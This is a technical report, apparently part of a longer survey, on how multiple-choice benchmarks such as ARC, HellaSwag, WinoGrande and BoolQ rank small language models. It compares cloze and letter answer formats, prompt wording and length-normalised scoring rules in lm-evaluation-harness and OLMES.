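| Test | Signal-to-noise ratio at 1B | Pairs predicted by accuracy | Pairs predicted by bits per byte |
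|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| Social IQA | 5.5 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

Bits per byte is the negative base-2 log of the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. It doesn't depend on the wrong options, so it can show improvements too small to change which option scores highest.

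When models are compared by accuracy, ARC-Easy is by far the best of these tests at ranking small models, and Social IQA is hardly better than a coin flip. HellaSwag scores are steady from checkpoint to checkpoint, but different models score very close together, which is why using bits per byte helps so much there. ARC-Challenge ranks models more reliably than PIQA, even though small models score much nearer to chance on it, so a low score is a reason to suspect a test but not enough to rule it out. These results come from models that differ in training text but not in design, and they may not carry over to released models that differ in both.

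More questions don't always help. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and Heineman and colleagues found that the 16 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios predicted the larger models' ranking better than the whole test did.

### Why one study got zero on LAMBADA

In their study of repeated training text, Chen and colleagues dropped several tests because the scores were uninformative. They report dropping five in the main text but list seven in the appendix: LAMBADA, BoolQ, RTE, CommonsenseQA, ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and SciQ. Every version of their model scored 0% on LAMBADA, which involves predicting the last word of a passage. They concluded that the test is too hard for a model with 150 million parameters.

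Size can't be the explanation, because Gangavarapu and colleagues' 166-million-parameter models score between 28% and 33% on LAMBADA. The difference in training is a more likely cause. Those models were trained on 100 billion tokens, about 1,300 times the 75 million used for Chen and colleagues' models. They also have a perplexity of about 11.5 on new text, compared with 44 to 55 for Chen and colleagues' models. These perplexities aren't strictly comparable, because the tokenisers and texts differ, but the gap is very large.

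The testing may also have been faulty. Chen and colleagues report about 5% on SciQ, a set of science questions, and call this near random. But SciQ questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A model has to be wrong very consistently to score 5%, and whatever caused that might have affected the LAMBADA results too.

The five tests that Chen and colleagues kept are not obviously better. They are HellaSwag, PIQA, ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande and COPA, a test about causes and effects with two options per question. According to the appendix, scores on each test varied by at least two points across eight versions of the model, but HellaSwag scores varied by only 1.1 points, from 25.1% to 26.2%, which is close to guessing. Scores varied most on COPA, from 50% to 60%, but COPA has only 100 questions. The highest and lowest scores of eight independent guessers would typically be about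 14 points apart, so a wide spread can be pure noise. Chen and colleagues rightly treat these scores only as supporting evidence.

How well a benchmark separates small models can depend heavily on how much training they have had. ARC-Easy was useless for Chen and colleagues, whose eight versions all scored nearly the same, but it is the strongest test in the other two studies. Anyone checking whether a test works at 135 million parameters should therefore use models trained about as much as the ones being compared.

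### HellaSwag without the questions

A benchmark can separate models reliably and still not measure what it is supposed to. *What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) deleted the questions from HellaSwag and scored the endings alone. On average, 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. Replacing the questions with "Lorem ipsum" filler text had a similar effect.

An unchanged prediction doesn't prove that the question was useless, since the right ending may be the most probable text with or without it. Accuracy is more informative, and it follows from the breakdown that Chizhov and colleagues give for each model:

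| Model | Accuracy with the question | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 70% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 47% |
| Granite 3.1 1B | 62% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59% | 44% |
| Pythia 1B | 46% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 42% | 32% |
| PleIAs 1B | 41% | 34% |

Given only the endings, SmolLM2 1.7B scores 27 points above chance, and adding the question raises its score by only another 18. Removing the questions changes the ranking of the models only by swapping the bottom two.

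This is partly because HellaSwag's correct endings come from video captions and how-to articles, while its wrong endings were generated by the original GPT model from 2018, which often wrote badly. In the question about the dog, "rinses the bucket off with soap and blow dry the dog's head" is ungrammatical, so a model can give it a low probability without knowing anything about dogs or baths.

Chizhov and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, review all 10,042 questions. It marked 21.1% as having at least one other option as good as the official answer, about 40% as having ungrammatical question text, and 3.7% as having a wrong official answer. These are one model's judgments, and the prompt identified the official answer, so Claude may have missed some that were wrong.

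GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, keeps 1,525 questions. It leaves out questions that Claude flagged for bad grammar, nonsense or several good answers, and questions whose options differ too much in length, which can also affect scores. It also leaves out every question that at least seven of the ten models tested answered correctly from the endings alone. On the remaining questions, the smaller models scored below chance when given only the endings. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because the last filter removed questions that these same models could answer that way. Models that played no part in the filtering would be a fairer check. Because GoldenSwag is smaller, the random error in a score is also about 2.6 times as large as on HellaSwag.

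### Whether the scores predict anything else

Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag should not be used in its current state, but a later study suggests that this is too strong if the aim is only to rank models. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 models on HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and Social IQA, and on a revised version of each. Three of the revisions, including GoldenSwag, ranked the models much as the originals did, but WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, did not.

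They then compared the rankings with those from eight other tasks that depend on unstated everyday knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what someone wrongly believes. None of the revisions was consistently better than its original at predicting these rankings. The clearest difference was on the False Beliefs task, where the correlation was 0.88 for the original WinoGrande and 0.35 for its revision, WinoWhat.

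So HellaSwag ranks models consistently despite its flaws. The scores without questions suggest this is because a model that is better at predicting text in general tends to do better whether or not the question is good. But a consistent ranking is not evidence of commonsense. If these benchmarks measured a broad commonsense ability, they should predict most of the eight tasks, but they predicted only two well, False Beliefs and TRIP, which is about whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on one of the other tasks by six places out of 23.

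Gevers and Daelemans also tested whether commonsense benchmark scores add information beyond a model's size and its scores on other kinds of test. They fitted a formula to five families of models and used it to predict the scores of a sixth. Adding the commonsense scores improved the predictions a lot for False Beliefs and TRIP, where the formula then explained 48% and 45% of the variation in accuracy. For the sarcasm and CEI tasks, the predictions were worse than giving every model the average score. In a separate analysis that adjusted for size, family and the other test scores, no correlation remained statistically significant, although 23 models are too few to rule out a real link.

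Some of the weak results may be due to the eight tasks. CEI has only 31 questions, so a single answer moves its score by more than three points, and noise like that would hide a real relationship.

A bigger limitation for small models is that the models compared range from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Almost any reasonable test will rank a 72-billion-parameter model above a 1-billion-parameter one, so two tests can easily agree over that range. Ten models of about 135 million parameters would have much closer scores, and HellaSwag and GoldenSwag could well rank them differently.

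## Fixing the prompt and the answer format

A benchmark supplies questions and answer options, but whoever runs it still has to decide what text the model sees. Two formats are common. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the software scores each answer text as a continuation of it. In the letter format, the prompt also lists the options, labelled A, B, C and so on, and the software scores the labels. Here is one ARC-Easy question in both formats:

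| | Cloze format | Letter format |
|---|---|---|
| First line of the prompt | Question: Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials? | The same |
| Options in the prompt | None | A. basalt / B. iron / C. magma / D. quartz |
| Last line of the prompt | Answer: | Answer: |
| Texts the software scores | basalt / iron / magma / quartz | A / B / C / D |
| Correct choice | iron | B |

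Scoring the answer texts can take one run of the model for each option. In the letter format, each label is a single token, so one run gives all four probabilities.

The cloze prompt refers to "the following materials" but doesn't list them. This is usually harmless, but *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) points out that the format can't handle an option such as "none of the above", which is meaningless unless the prompt includes the other options.

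### Why weak models score near chance on letters

To get this question about Earth's core right in the cloze format, a model only has to give "iron" a higher probability than the other three materials. It can learn to do that directly from ordinary text about Earth's core. The letter format also requires the model to compare the options and put the highest probability on the letter next to the best one. A model can learn the fact without learning to do this, and it then tends to favor certain letters regardless of what the options say.

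Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight instruction-trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and found an extreme case of choosing by position. One of their tests, HaluEval, always lists a correct answer first and a made-up one second. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% in the letter format, but 0.5% when the researchers reversed the options. Its cloze score was 47.6%, about what guessing would give, so the 97.5% came from choosing whichever option was listed first. TinyLlama-1.1B favored the second option, scoring 18.8% in the original order and 80.2% in reverse.

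On ARC-Easy, SmolLM2-135M, SmolLM2-360M and TinyLlama-1.1B fell to chance accuracy when they had to answer with a letter. Both Qwen2.5 models, Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM2-1.7B did better with letters than in the cloze format. So in a table of models under 2 billion parameters, often only some will be able to use the letter format.

Gu and colleagues found the same split among 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest scored between 24% and 28% in the letter format, where guessing gives 25%. In the cloze format, the same eight scored between 31% and 50%, enough to tell them apart. Size doesn't fully explain the weak letter scores, since five of the eight models have about 7 billion parameters. StableLM2-1.6B beat one of those five, Falcon-7B, by 50.6% to 27.2% in the letter format but lost to it by 47.3% to 49.7% in the cloze format.

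Models can learn the letter format suddenly during training. When Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU, its letter score stayed near chance until about 400 billion training tokens, then rose past its cloze score. But 400 billion tokens is not enough for every model. OLMo-7B, an earlier model of the same size, scored 28.3% with letters and 40.5% with cloze at the end of training. SmolLM2-135M was trained on 2 trillion tokens and still answers by position.

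Developers who test a model during training therefore tend to use the cloze format, as *FineWeb2* (2025) does. Yang and colleagues plotted both formats for two training runs. The cloze curves were smooth and clearly separate, while the letter curves stayed near 25% and kept crossing.

### Two models that swap places

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models in both formats. Two of the smallest base models show how much the choice can matter. These are their scores with no worked examples in the prompt:

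| Test | Llama-3.2-1B, cloze | Qwen3-0.6B-Base, cloze | Llama-3.2-1B, letters | Qwen3-0.6B-Base, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 55.0% | 52.4% | 67.4% | 81.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 35.5% | 33.7% | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 39.0% | 36.0% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 39.2% | 27.4% | 51.7% | 58.6% |
| HellaSwag | 62.7% | 50.7% | 25.1% | 29.7% |
| PIQA | 76.7% | 70.9% | 49.1% | 60.2% |
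| WinoGrande | 59.0% | 55.7% | 49.5% | 50.7% |

Llama-3.2-1B is ahead on all eight tests, including MMLU, in the cloze format, and Qwen3-0.6B-Base is ahead on all eight in the letter format.

Lee and colleagues' letter prompts for ARC list the options and also put "Question:" and "Answer:" around the question, while their cloze prompts contain only the question. Some of the gap between a model's cloze and letter scores could come from those two extra words.

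The better format also depends on the test. In HellaSwag, a model has to continue a text, which is what models learn to do in pretraining, and both small models score close to chance when they have to answer with a letter. Across all 22 models, HellaSwag scores averaged 70.8% in the cloze format and 34.4% with letters, while ARC-Challenge scores averaged 41.5% in the cloze format and 77.8% with letters. Only six of the 22 models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so these averages mostly reflect larger models.

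Instruction training widens the difference. The instruction-trained version of Llama-3.2-1B scores 54.6% on ARC-Challenge in the letter format, ten points more than the base model, but gains only 0.4 points in the cloze format. The extra training probably taught it a good deal about answering multiple-choice questions but very little science.

### Worked examples

Many prompts put a few solved examples before the real question. Papers call a prompt with five examples "5-shot" and a prompt with none "0-shot". There is conflicting advice on when a base model needs examples. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the cloze format without examples, on the grounds that only the letter format typically needs them. *Global PIQA* (2025), which extends PIQA to more than 100 languages, warns that without examples, the cloze format can be hard for base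 models.

Lee and colleagues' results on ARC-Easy support the warning about cloze more than the claim about letters:

| Model and format | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, cloze | 55.0% | 61.1% | 65.9% | 68.8% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base, cloze | 52.4% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 70.7% | 71.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, letters | 67.4% | 49.9% | 47.1% | 46.0% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base, letters | 81.4% | 82.6% | 83.2% | 83.4% | 83.8% |

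Ten examples raise the cloze scores by 15 and 19 points, and most of the gain comes from the first five. A single example puts Qwen3-0.6B-Base ahead of Llama-3.2-1B on both ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, so the ranking can reverse without changing the format. On HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, ten examples change each model's cloze score by less than one point. The warning in *Global PIQA* therefore doesn't seem to apply to the original PIQA, at least for these two models.

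Llama-3.2-1B's sharp drop on letters is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues drew the examples at random and averaged over five draws. A random draw can contain mostly one letter, which might bias a model towards that letter, but Qwen3-0.6B-Base was given examples drawn the same way and improved slightly.

Gu and colleagues choose five examples per test by hand to avoid an unbalanced random sample. They go through the training questions in order, skip ambiguous ones, vary the topics and make sure no answer letter dominates. The exact choice then matters little. Replacing three of the five examples changed Pythia-1B's score by 0.7 points on ARC-Easy, 1.0 on OpenBookQA and 0.3 on PIQA.

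Many papers still put a different number of examples in the prompt for each test. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) uses none for ARC-Easy, 25 for ARC-Challenge and 10 for HellaSwag, so the gap between its two ARC scores reflects the different prompts as well as the difficulty of the questions.

### Wording, spaces and line breaks

OLMES puts "Question:" before most questions and "Answer:" after them. For PIQA it replaces "Question:" with "Goal:". In the cloze format it adds nothing to HellaSwag or WinoGrande, because their items are already texts to continue.

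Gu and colleagues tested a rewording that changed "Answer:" to "Correct answer:", added a blank line before it, and replaced the full stop after each option letter with a bracket. Pythia-1B's score changed by 0.1 points on ARC-Easy and 0.3 on PIQA. On OpenBookQA it dropped from 40.4% to 38.6%, and to 37.6% when the examples changed too, a total drop of 2.8 points, or 14 of the 500 questions.

Gu and colleagues conclude that scores are stable, because each model's average over the original prompt and three variants was within 1.4 points of its original score. Averaging hides some of the variation, but giving every model the same prompt also makes comparisons more reliable, because any effect the models share cancels out. The new wording lowered all five models' OpenBookQA scores by between 0.4 and 1.8 points, so the gap between any two models changed by at most 1.4 points. These were mild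 changes, though, and Gu and colleagues expect larger effects from unnatural prompts, such as ones with rare symbols as labels.

Spaces matter because most tokenisers treat an "A" at the start of a line and an "A" after a space as different tokens. In an ordinary letter prompt, each label in the list starts a line, but the label after "Answer:" follows a space. OLMES adds a space before each label in the list so that the two match. Gu and colleagues show the mismatch with two tokenisers but don't measure its effect on scores.

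Spacing can also distort scores in the cloze format. The usual token for a word in running text includes the space before it. If the prompt ends with a space after "Answer:", the answer has to begin with a less common token, and its probability can drop for reasons unrelated to the question. The space should go at the start of each answer. The number of line breaks needs to be fixed too, and OLMES uses two between worked examples.

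### How WinoGrande becomes two sentences

WinoGrande has a blank inside the sentence, so the software fills the blank with each option in turn and scores the words that follow it. For the question about the surgeons Sarah and Maria, it computes the probability of "always got the easier cases" after a beginning that ends in "so Sarah" and then after the same beginning with "so Maria". The name that makes the ending more probable counts as the answer. *WinoDict* (2022) describes this procedure for GPT-3 and Google's PaLM.

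Because the scored words are identical, neither option can score higher just because it is shorter or more common. *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018) tested this method on 273 Winograd questions, an older set of the same kind. Scoring only the ending fixed more than 62% of the mistakes one model made when the whole sentence was scored. Many of those mistakes came from the probability of the inserted word.

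*WinoWhat* (2025) objects that an ending may follow one option more naturally for grammatical reasons, which have little to do with understanding. It rewrites the sentences to put the blank last, so the software scores the option instead of the ending. This removes the grammatical problem, but a common name can again score higher than a rare one. The older method of scoring the ending is the right one for comparisons with published WinoGrande scores.

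### Different scores for the same model and test

LLaMA-65B's two MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8% come from a comparison that Hugging Face made in 2023, after users noticed that its leaderboard disagreed with the LLaMA paper. All three programs in the comparison listed the options and used five worked examples. Their prompts differed only in small ways, such as a line naming the topic or the word "Choices:". The main difference was in what they scored:

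| Program | What decides the answer | LLaMA-65B | LLaMA-7B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU code | The most probable of the four letters | 63.6% | 35.1% | 25.4% |
| Stanford's HELM | The text the model generates, which must be the correct letter | 63.7% | 33.9% | 27.8% |
| EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 version | The most probable full answer, letter and text together | 48.8% | 34.2% | 35.0% |

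On MMLU, Falcon-7B beat LLaMA-7B by 0.8 points in the harness but lost by 6.1 and 9.7 points in the other two implementations. Falcon-7B scored near chance when only the answer letters were scored. The harness also scored the answer text, which captured some of the model's knowledge but lowered LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 points. The harness developers later changed their code to match the original MMLU implementation, so older and newer harness scores aren't comparable either.

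Published ARC-Challenge scores vary for similar reasons. Gu and colleagues collected six for Llama-2-7B, ranging from 43.2% in the Mistral 7B paper to 53.7% in Meta's model card for Llama 3. The model scores 54.2% under OLMES. The number of examples in the prompt seems to explain much of the spread. The Llama 2 paper and Hugging Face's leaderboard both used the cloze format with the same length correction, but the paper used no examples and the leaderboard used 25. The leaderboard scores are higher by 5.1 points for MPT-7B, 5.5 for Falcon-7B, 7.2 for Llama-2-7B and 10.0 for Llama-2-13B. Comparing one model's score from the paper with another's from the leaderboard could easily rank them wrongly.

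The choice of format can also hide a large difference between models. On the leaderboard, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B are less than a point apart, at 59.4% and 60.2%. Meta's model card also uses 25 examples, but with lettered answers, and the two models score 67.6% and 78.6%.

### The OLMES rules

OLMES covers ten tests, including all nine in the list of common small-model benchmarks, and its main rules are:

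- Use the official test questions if their answers are public, and the validation questions otherwise. If there are more than 1,500, use a fixed random sample of 1,000.
- Use the exact prompt given for each test, with the same five hand-picked examples.
- In the cloze format, apply the length correction assigned to the test.
- Run every model in both formats and report the higher score.
- Follow the fixed settings for details such as start tokens and numerical precision.

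Ai2 used the standard for its own Olmo and Tulu models. Most of the rules are easy to accept. An exception is sampling 1,000 questions, which saves a lot of computing for large models but much less for small ones. Sampling also makes the random error in a HellaSwag score about three times as large as it would be with all 10,042 questions.

### Taking each model's better format

The rule about reporting the higher score is more disputed. On ARC-Challenge, it takes StableLM2-1.6B's score from letters and TinyLlama-1.1B's from the cloze format:

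| Model | Cloze | Letters | OLMES score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2-1.6B | 47.3% | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 38.1% | 26.4% | 38.1% |
| Gap | 9.2 points | 24.2 points | 12.5 points |

Gu and colleagues argue for the rule because it lets one table cover very different models. Letters alone would put TinyLlama-1.1B at chance, although it clearly has some of the knowledge. The cloze format alone would give Llama-3-70B 69.0%, although it can get 93.7% with letters. The rule also limits the damage from position habits, because a model that always picks B will usually do better in the cloze format, and the table will use that score. A high letter score still reflects knowledge, since neither guessing nor always picking the same letter gets a model far above 25% on a balanced test.

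A low letter score doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge. With five examples, Lee and colleagues' best ARC-Challenge score for Qwen3-0.6B-Base is 66.3%, using letters, and their best for Llama-3.2-1B is 37.3%, using the cloze format. The gap is 29 points, but it is only 3.4 when both models use the cloze format. We can't tell from scores in different formats how much of the 29 points comes from knowing science and how much from practice with multiple-choice questions. A developer could also raise a model's score by adding quizzes to the training text, without teaching it any new science.

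Taking the higher of two noisy scores also inflates results slightly. Pythia-1B's BoolQ score under OLMES is 56.8%, which comes from the answer-letter format because the cloze format gave 56.6%. The difference is two questions out of 1,000, and both scores are below the 62.2% a model would get by always answering "yes".

Lee and colleagues train a classifier to choose the format for each question. This raises Llama-3.2-1B's score from 76.7% to 88.4% on PIQA and from 62.7% to 71.8% on HellaSwag. These gains are probably not real, because the classifier's listed inputs include the position of the correct answer. If the model always picked A in the letter format, the classifier could send every question whose answer is A to that format, where the model would be right, and send the rest to the cloze format. With correct answers spread evenly over the positions, this would give 88.3% on PIQA (50%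 plus 76.7% of the other 50%) and 72.0% on HellaSwag, both within 0.2 points of the reported scores.

Yang and colleagues reject choosing the better format and say that they report final scores on letters, but they probably used letters for some tests and the cloze format for others. They give Qwen3-0.6B-Base 66.1% on ARC-Challenge, which is close to its letter score in Lee and colleagues' tests, but 47.1% on HellaSwag, which is much closer to its cloze score. Mixing formats this way would still be fair to the models, since all of them would get the same format on each test.

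Reporting both formats in separate columns avoids most of these problems. It adds only one short run per question and shows readers when a lead depends on the format. But the columns may conflict, as they do for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and a developer can then advertise whichever is more flattering. Naming the main format before running any models prevents this.

### Prompts refined by a model's own makers

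Yang and colleagues refined the prompts for several tests to make scores steadier during training. For tests with written answers, they also adjusted the prompts and chose the worked examples more carefully. Steadier scores are a good reason to do this, and the team ran all the models through the same pipeline. But people who adjust a prompt while watching their own model can, even without intending to, choose one that suits it unusually well, and nobody has adjusted the prompt for the competing models.

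There is no sign that this decided their results, since IronLLM-0.6B comes first on only 8 of 19 tests. Still, its lead over Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K is 1.9 points, and ordinary rewording of the prompt changed Pythia-1B's score on OpenBookQA by almost as much. A lead that small needs a second run with a prompt written by someone else. The 5.5-point lead on HellaSwag is less likely to be due to wording alone.

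### A default for models under 2 billion parameters

The cloze format should be the main one at this size, because many of the models can't use letters at all. A reasonable set of defaults is:

- **Main score:** cloze format for every model and every test, with all the available questions.
- **Second column:** letters for ARC, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Leave out HellaSwag, where even small models that can use letters score higher in the cloze format, and WinoGrande, where their letter scores stay near chance.
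- **Option order:** run the letter format in the original and reversed order, and flag any model whose score changes a lot.
- **Worked examples:** the five OLMES examples for each test, in the same order for every model.
- **Wording:** the OLMES prompts, with the space at the start of the answer and not at the end of the prompt.
- **WinoGrande:** fill the blank both ways and score the words after it.
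- **Record:** publish one complete prompt per test, including the examples.

Five examples are a less certain choice for the smallest models, because Lee and colleagues tested no models with fewer than 600 million parameters. When comparing 135-million-parameter models, it is worth also running ARC without examples to see whether the ranking stays the same.

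## How raw and length-normalised accuracy are computed

In the cloze format, choosing the option with the highest summed log-probability puts long answers at a disadvantage. Several scoring rules are meant to correct for this, and they can give different accuracies for the same model output.

### Four rules applied to one question

Let x be the question, y an answer option and log P(y | x) the option's summed log-probability. A blog post by EleutherAI sets out four ways to score y:

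- The raw rule uses log P(y | x) as it is. The winner is the option that the model would be most likely to write in full straight after the question.
- The token rule uses log P(y | x) / (number of tokens in y). The winner has the highest average log-probability per token.
- The character or byte rule uses log P(y | x) / (number of characters or bytes in y). The winner has the highest average log-probability per character or byte.
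- The pointwise mutual information (PMI) rule uses log P(y | x) − log P(y | u), where u is a prompt without the question. The winner is the option whose probability the question raises by the largest factor.

In lm-evaluation-harness, acc is the score under the raw rule and acc_norm is the score under the character rule. Multiple-choice tasks report both by default, according to the harness's *Scoring & Metrics*. PMI is available as acc_mutual_info.

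In an invented example, the question is "To stop the apple slices in a fruit salad going brown,". Option A is " use salt" and option B, the correct one, is " coat the slices with lemon juice". The byte counts include the space at the start of each option.

| | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 | 7 | |
| Bytes | 9 | 33 | |
| Log-probability with the question | −9.0 | −16.5 | |
| Log-probability without the question | −10.0 | −21.0 | |
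| **Raw score** | −9.0 | −16.5 | A |
| **Score per token** | −9.0 / 2 = −4.50 | −16.5 / 7 = −2.36 | B |
| **Score per byte** | −9.0 / 9 = −1.00 | −16.5 / 33 = −0.50 | B |
| **PMI score** | −9.0 + 10.0 = 1.0 | −16.5 + 21.0 = 4.5 | B |

The model is about 1,800 times as likely to write A as B, so A has the higher raw score. B's tokens are much easier to predict on average, though, with a geometric mean probability of about 9%, against 1% for A. B also has the higher PMI because adding the question makes B about 90 times as probable, and A about 2.7 times.

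The length rules and PMI agree here, but they measure different things. Suppose a third option, " call the number on the back of the card", has 40 bytes, 9 tokens and a log-probability of −18.0. It scores −0.45 per byte and −2.0 per token, so it beats B on both because it is a long run of predictable words, although it has nothing to do with apples. If its log-probability without the question is −17.0, its PMI score is −1.0, and B still wins under PMI.

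PMI takes an extra run of the model for each option, while the other three rules reuse the same log-probabilities. It also requires a choice of prompt u. Biderman and colleagues list an empty text, the special token that marks the start of a text, and a placeholder such as "Answer:", which Gu and colleagues use. PMI is meant for options with unusual wording. Gu and colleagues give the example of "whirlpool bath", which a model is less likely to write than "bathtub". GPT-3's developers used PMI for ARC, OpenBookQA and the reading test RACE, and EleutherAI notes that the only reason they gave was improved performance.

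### How the rule can reverse a ranking

If the correct option is longer than all the wrong ones, dividing by length can turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse. Log-probabilities are negative, so if the correct option already has the one closest to zero, dividing it by the largest number of characters keeps it closest to zero. If the correct option is the shortest, dividing can only turn right answers into wrong ones.

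This toy test has four questions with two options each. In the first two, the correct option has 10 characters and the wrong one has 30. In the last two, the lengths are swapped. Each cell gives the correct option's score first and the wrong option's second.

| Question | X, raw | X, per character | Y, raw | Y, per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct option short) | −8 / −27, right | −0.80 / −0.90, right | −9 / −30, right | −0.90 / −1.00, right |
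| 2 (correct option short) | −11 / −24, right | −1.10 / −0.80, wrong | −7 / −24, right | −0.70 / −0.80, right |
| 3 (correct option long) | −15 / −16, right | −0.50 / −1.60, right | −21 / −12, wrong | −0.70 / −1.20, right |
| 4 (correct option long) | −30 / −9, wrong | −1.00 / −0.90, wrong | −27 / −8, wrong | −0.90 / −0.80, wrong |
| **Accuracy** | **75%** | **50%** | **50%** | **75%** |

Both models get question 2 right with raw scoring, but only model X gets question 3 right, so X leads by 25 points on raw accuracy. When scores are divided by the number of characters, both get question 3 right but only model Y gets question 2 right, so Y leads by 25 points on normalised accuracy. A real test contains a mixture of such questions, so the ranking can depend on how long the test's correct answers tend to be.

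A table with X's raw score from one paper and Y's normalised score from another would show a tie at 75%. Neither rule is automatically fairer. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* reports that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long answers.

### Why dividing by tokens depends on the tokeniser

Suppose two models give exactly the same probability to every text but use different tokenisers. Their raw scores are identical, but their scores per token can differ. In this invented example, the first tokeniser has a single token for "vinegar" and the second splits the word in two:

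| | " rinse with vinegar" | " rinse with warm water" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, both models | −12.0 | −15.0 | vinegar |
| Per token, first tokeniser | −12.0 / 3 = −4.00 | −15.0 / 4 = −3.75 | warm water |
| Per token, second tokeniser | −12.0 / 4 = −3.00 | −15.0 / 4 = −3.75 | vinegar |
| Per character, both models | −12.0 / 19 = −0.63 | −15.0 / 22 = −0.68 | vinegar |

Splitting a word into more tokens raises the option's score per token, because the same negative log-probability is divided by a larger number. A tokeniser that splits a rare word into many pieces can therefore favour the option that contains it. EleutherAI left per-token normalisation out of its harness because it wants every task to be independent of the tokeniser.

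Gu and colleagues consider this argument irrelevant because the rule only ranks the options for one model at a time, and that model's tokeniser doesn't change. They are right that nobody compares scores per token between models. But the vinegar example shows that the tokeniser can still affect which option ranks first, and therefore the model's accuracy.

Gu and colleagues found only minor differences between dividing by tokens and by characters when the answers were fairly long or similar in length. The choice is most likely to matter for short answers that contain rare words, and for languages that one model's tokeniser splits into far more pieces than another's.

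### Characters, bytes and the leading space

EleutherAI's post and Biderman and colleagues say that acc_norm divides by bytes, while Gu and colleagues say it divides by characters. The code in lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics* shows that acc_norm divides by the number of characters, and that a separate score, acc_bytes, divides by the number of bytes. An older version of the code, in a copy on Hugging Face, also uses characters for acc_norm.

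For most English tests, it doesn't matter whether length is counted in bytes or characters, because UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses one byte for each unaccented English letter, digit or space. An "é" takes two bytes, and a curly apostrophe or a Bangla letter takes three. But if every option has the same number of bytes per character, the top-scoring option stays the same because all the scores shrink by the same factor.

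When the options mix scripts, normalising by characters can select a different answer from normalising by bytes. Suppose one option has 10 Bangla letters, another has 12 English letters, and both have a log-probability of −12. Per character, the English option ranks higher, with a score of −1.0 against −1.2. Per byte, the Bangla option ranks higher, with −0.4 against −1.0, because its 10 letters take up 30 bytes. A Bangla science test could easily contain such a pair, since its options may include a chemical formula or an English abbreviation.

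The leading space can matter in English too. By default, the harness puts a space between the question and the answer, as lm-evaluation-harness' *your first task* explains, and the model's probability for the answer includes that space. The older code leaves the space out when it measures the option's length. The current code probably does too, since the space is still a separate setting and not part of the option. OLMES includes the space in the length.

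Counting it adds one character to every option, which helps short options most. Take " ice" with a log-probability of −6.0 and " hot water" with −17.5:

| | " ice" | " hot water" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space not counted | −6.0 / 3 = −2.00 | −17.5 / 9 = −1.94 | hot water |
| Space counted | −6.0 / 4 = −1.50 | −17.5 / 10 = −1.75 | ice |

HellaSwag endings are often 50 characters or longer, so counting one more character will rarely change which ending scores highest. It is more likely to change the result for one-word answers, which are common in CommonsenseQA. The effect on a whole test is probably small, but it can make two programs give slightly different values of acc_norm from identical log-probabilities.

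The older code also has a more serious problem that affects anyone who requested PMI scores. It stores all the log-probabilities computed with the question, then all those computed without it, but splits the list as if the two kinds alternated. With two options, the "PMI score" for A becomes A's log-probability minus B's, when it should be A's log-probability with the question minus A's log-probability without it. The code also computes acc and acc_norm from the wrongly split list, so requesting PMI can corrupt those scores too. Anyone with PMI results from an old version of the harness should check how that version splits the list, or rerun the test.

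### WinoGrande, letters and BoolQ

None of these corrections should change accuracy on WinoGrande. The harness puts each choice into its own copy of the sentence's beginning, as lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Class* describes, and scores the same ending after both. Each correction therefore divides both scores by the same number or subtracts the same amount from both.

If acc and acc_norm differ in a WinoGrande table, the cause is probably a software fault. The older harness code would produce this difference if a user requested acc_norm, because it divides by the length of the choices, which in WinoGrande are the sentence beginnings, and not by the length of the endings it scores. A long name and a short name would then give different divisors.

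Length also makes no difference in the letter format, because "A" and "B" are each one character and normally one token. PMI can still make a difference, because a model may give "A" a higher probability than "B" even without a question in the prompt.

BoolQ is a case where the correction changes scores by accident. Both possible answers are normally single tokens, so there is no length penalty to remove. But "yes" has three letters and "no" has two, so the character rule divides the log-probability of "yes" by a larger number and moves it closer to zero. "Yes" wins whenever

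log P(yes) / 3 > log P(no) / 2, which is the same as P(yes) > P(no)^1.5.

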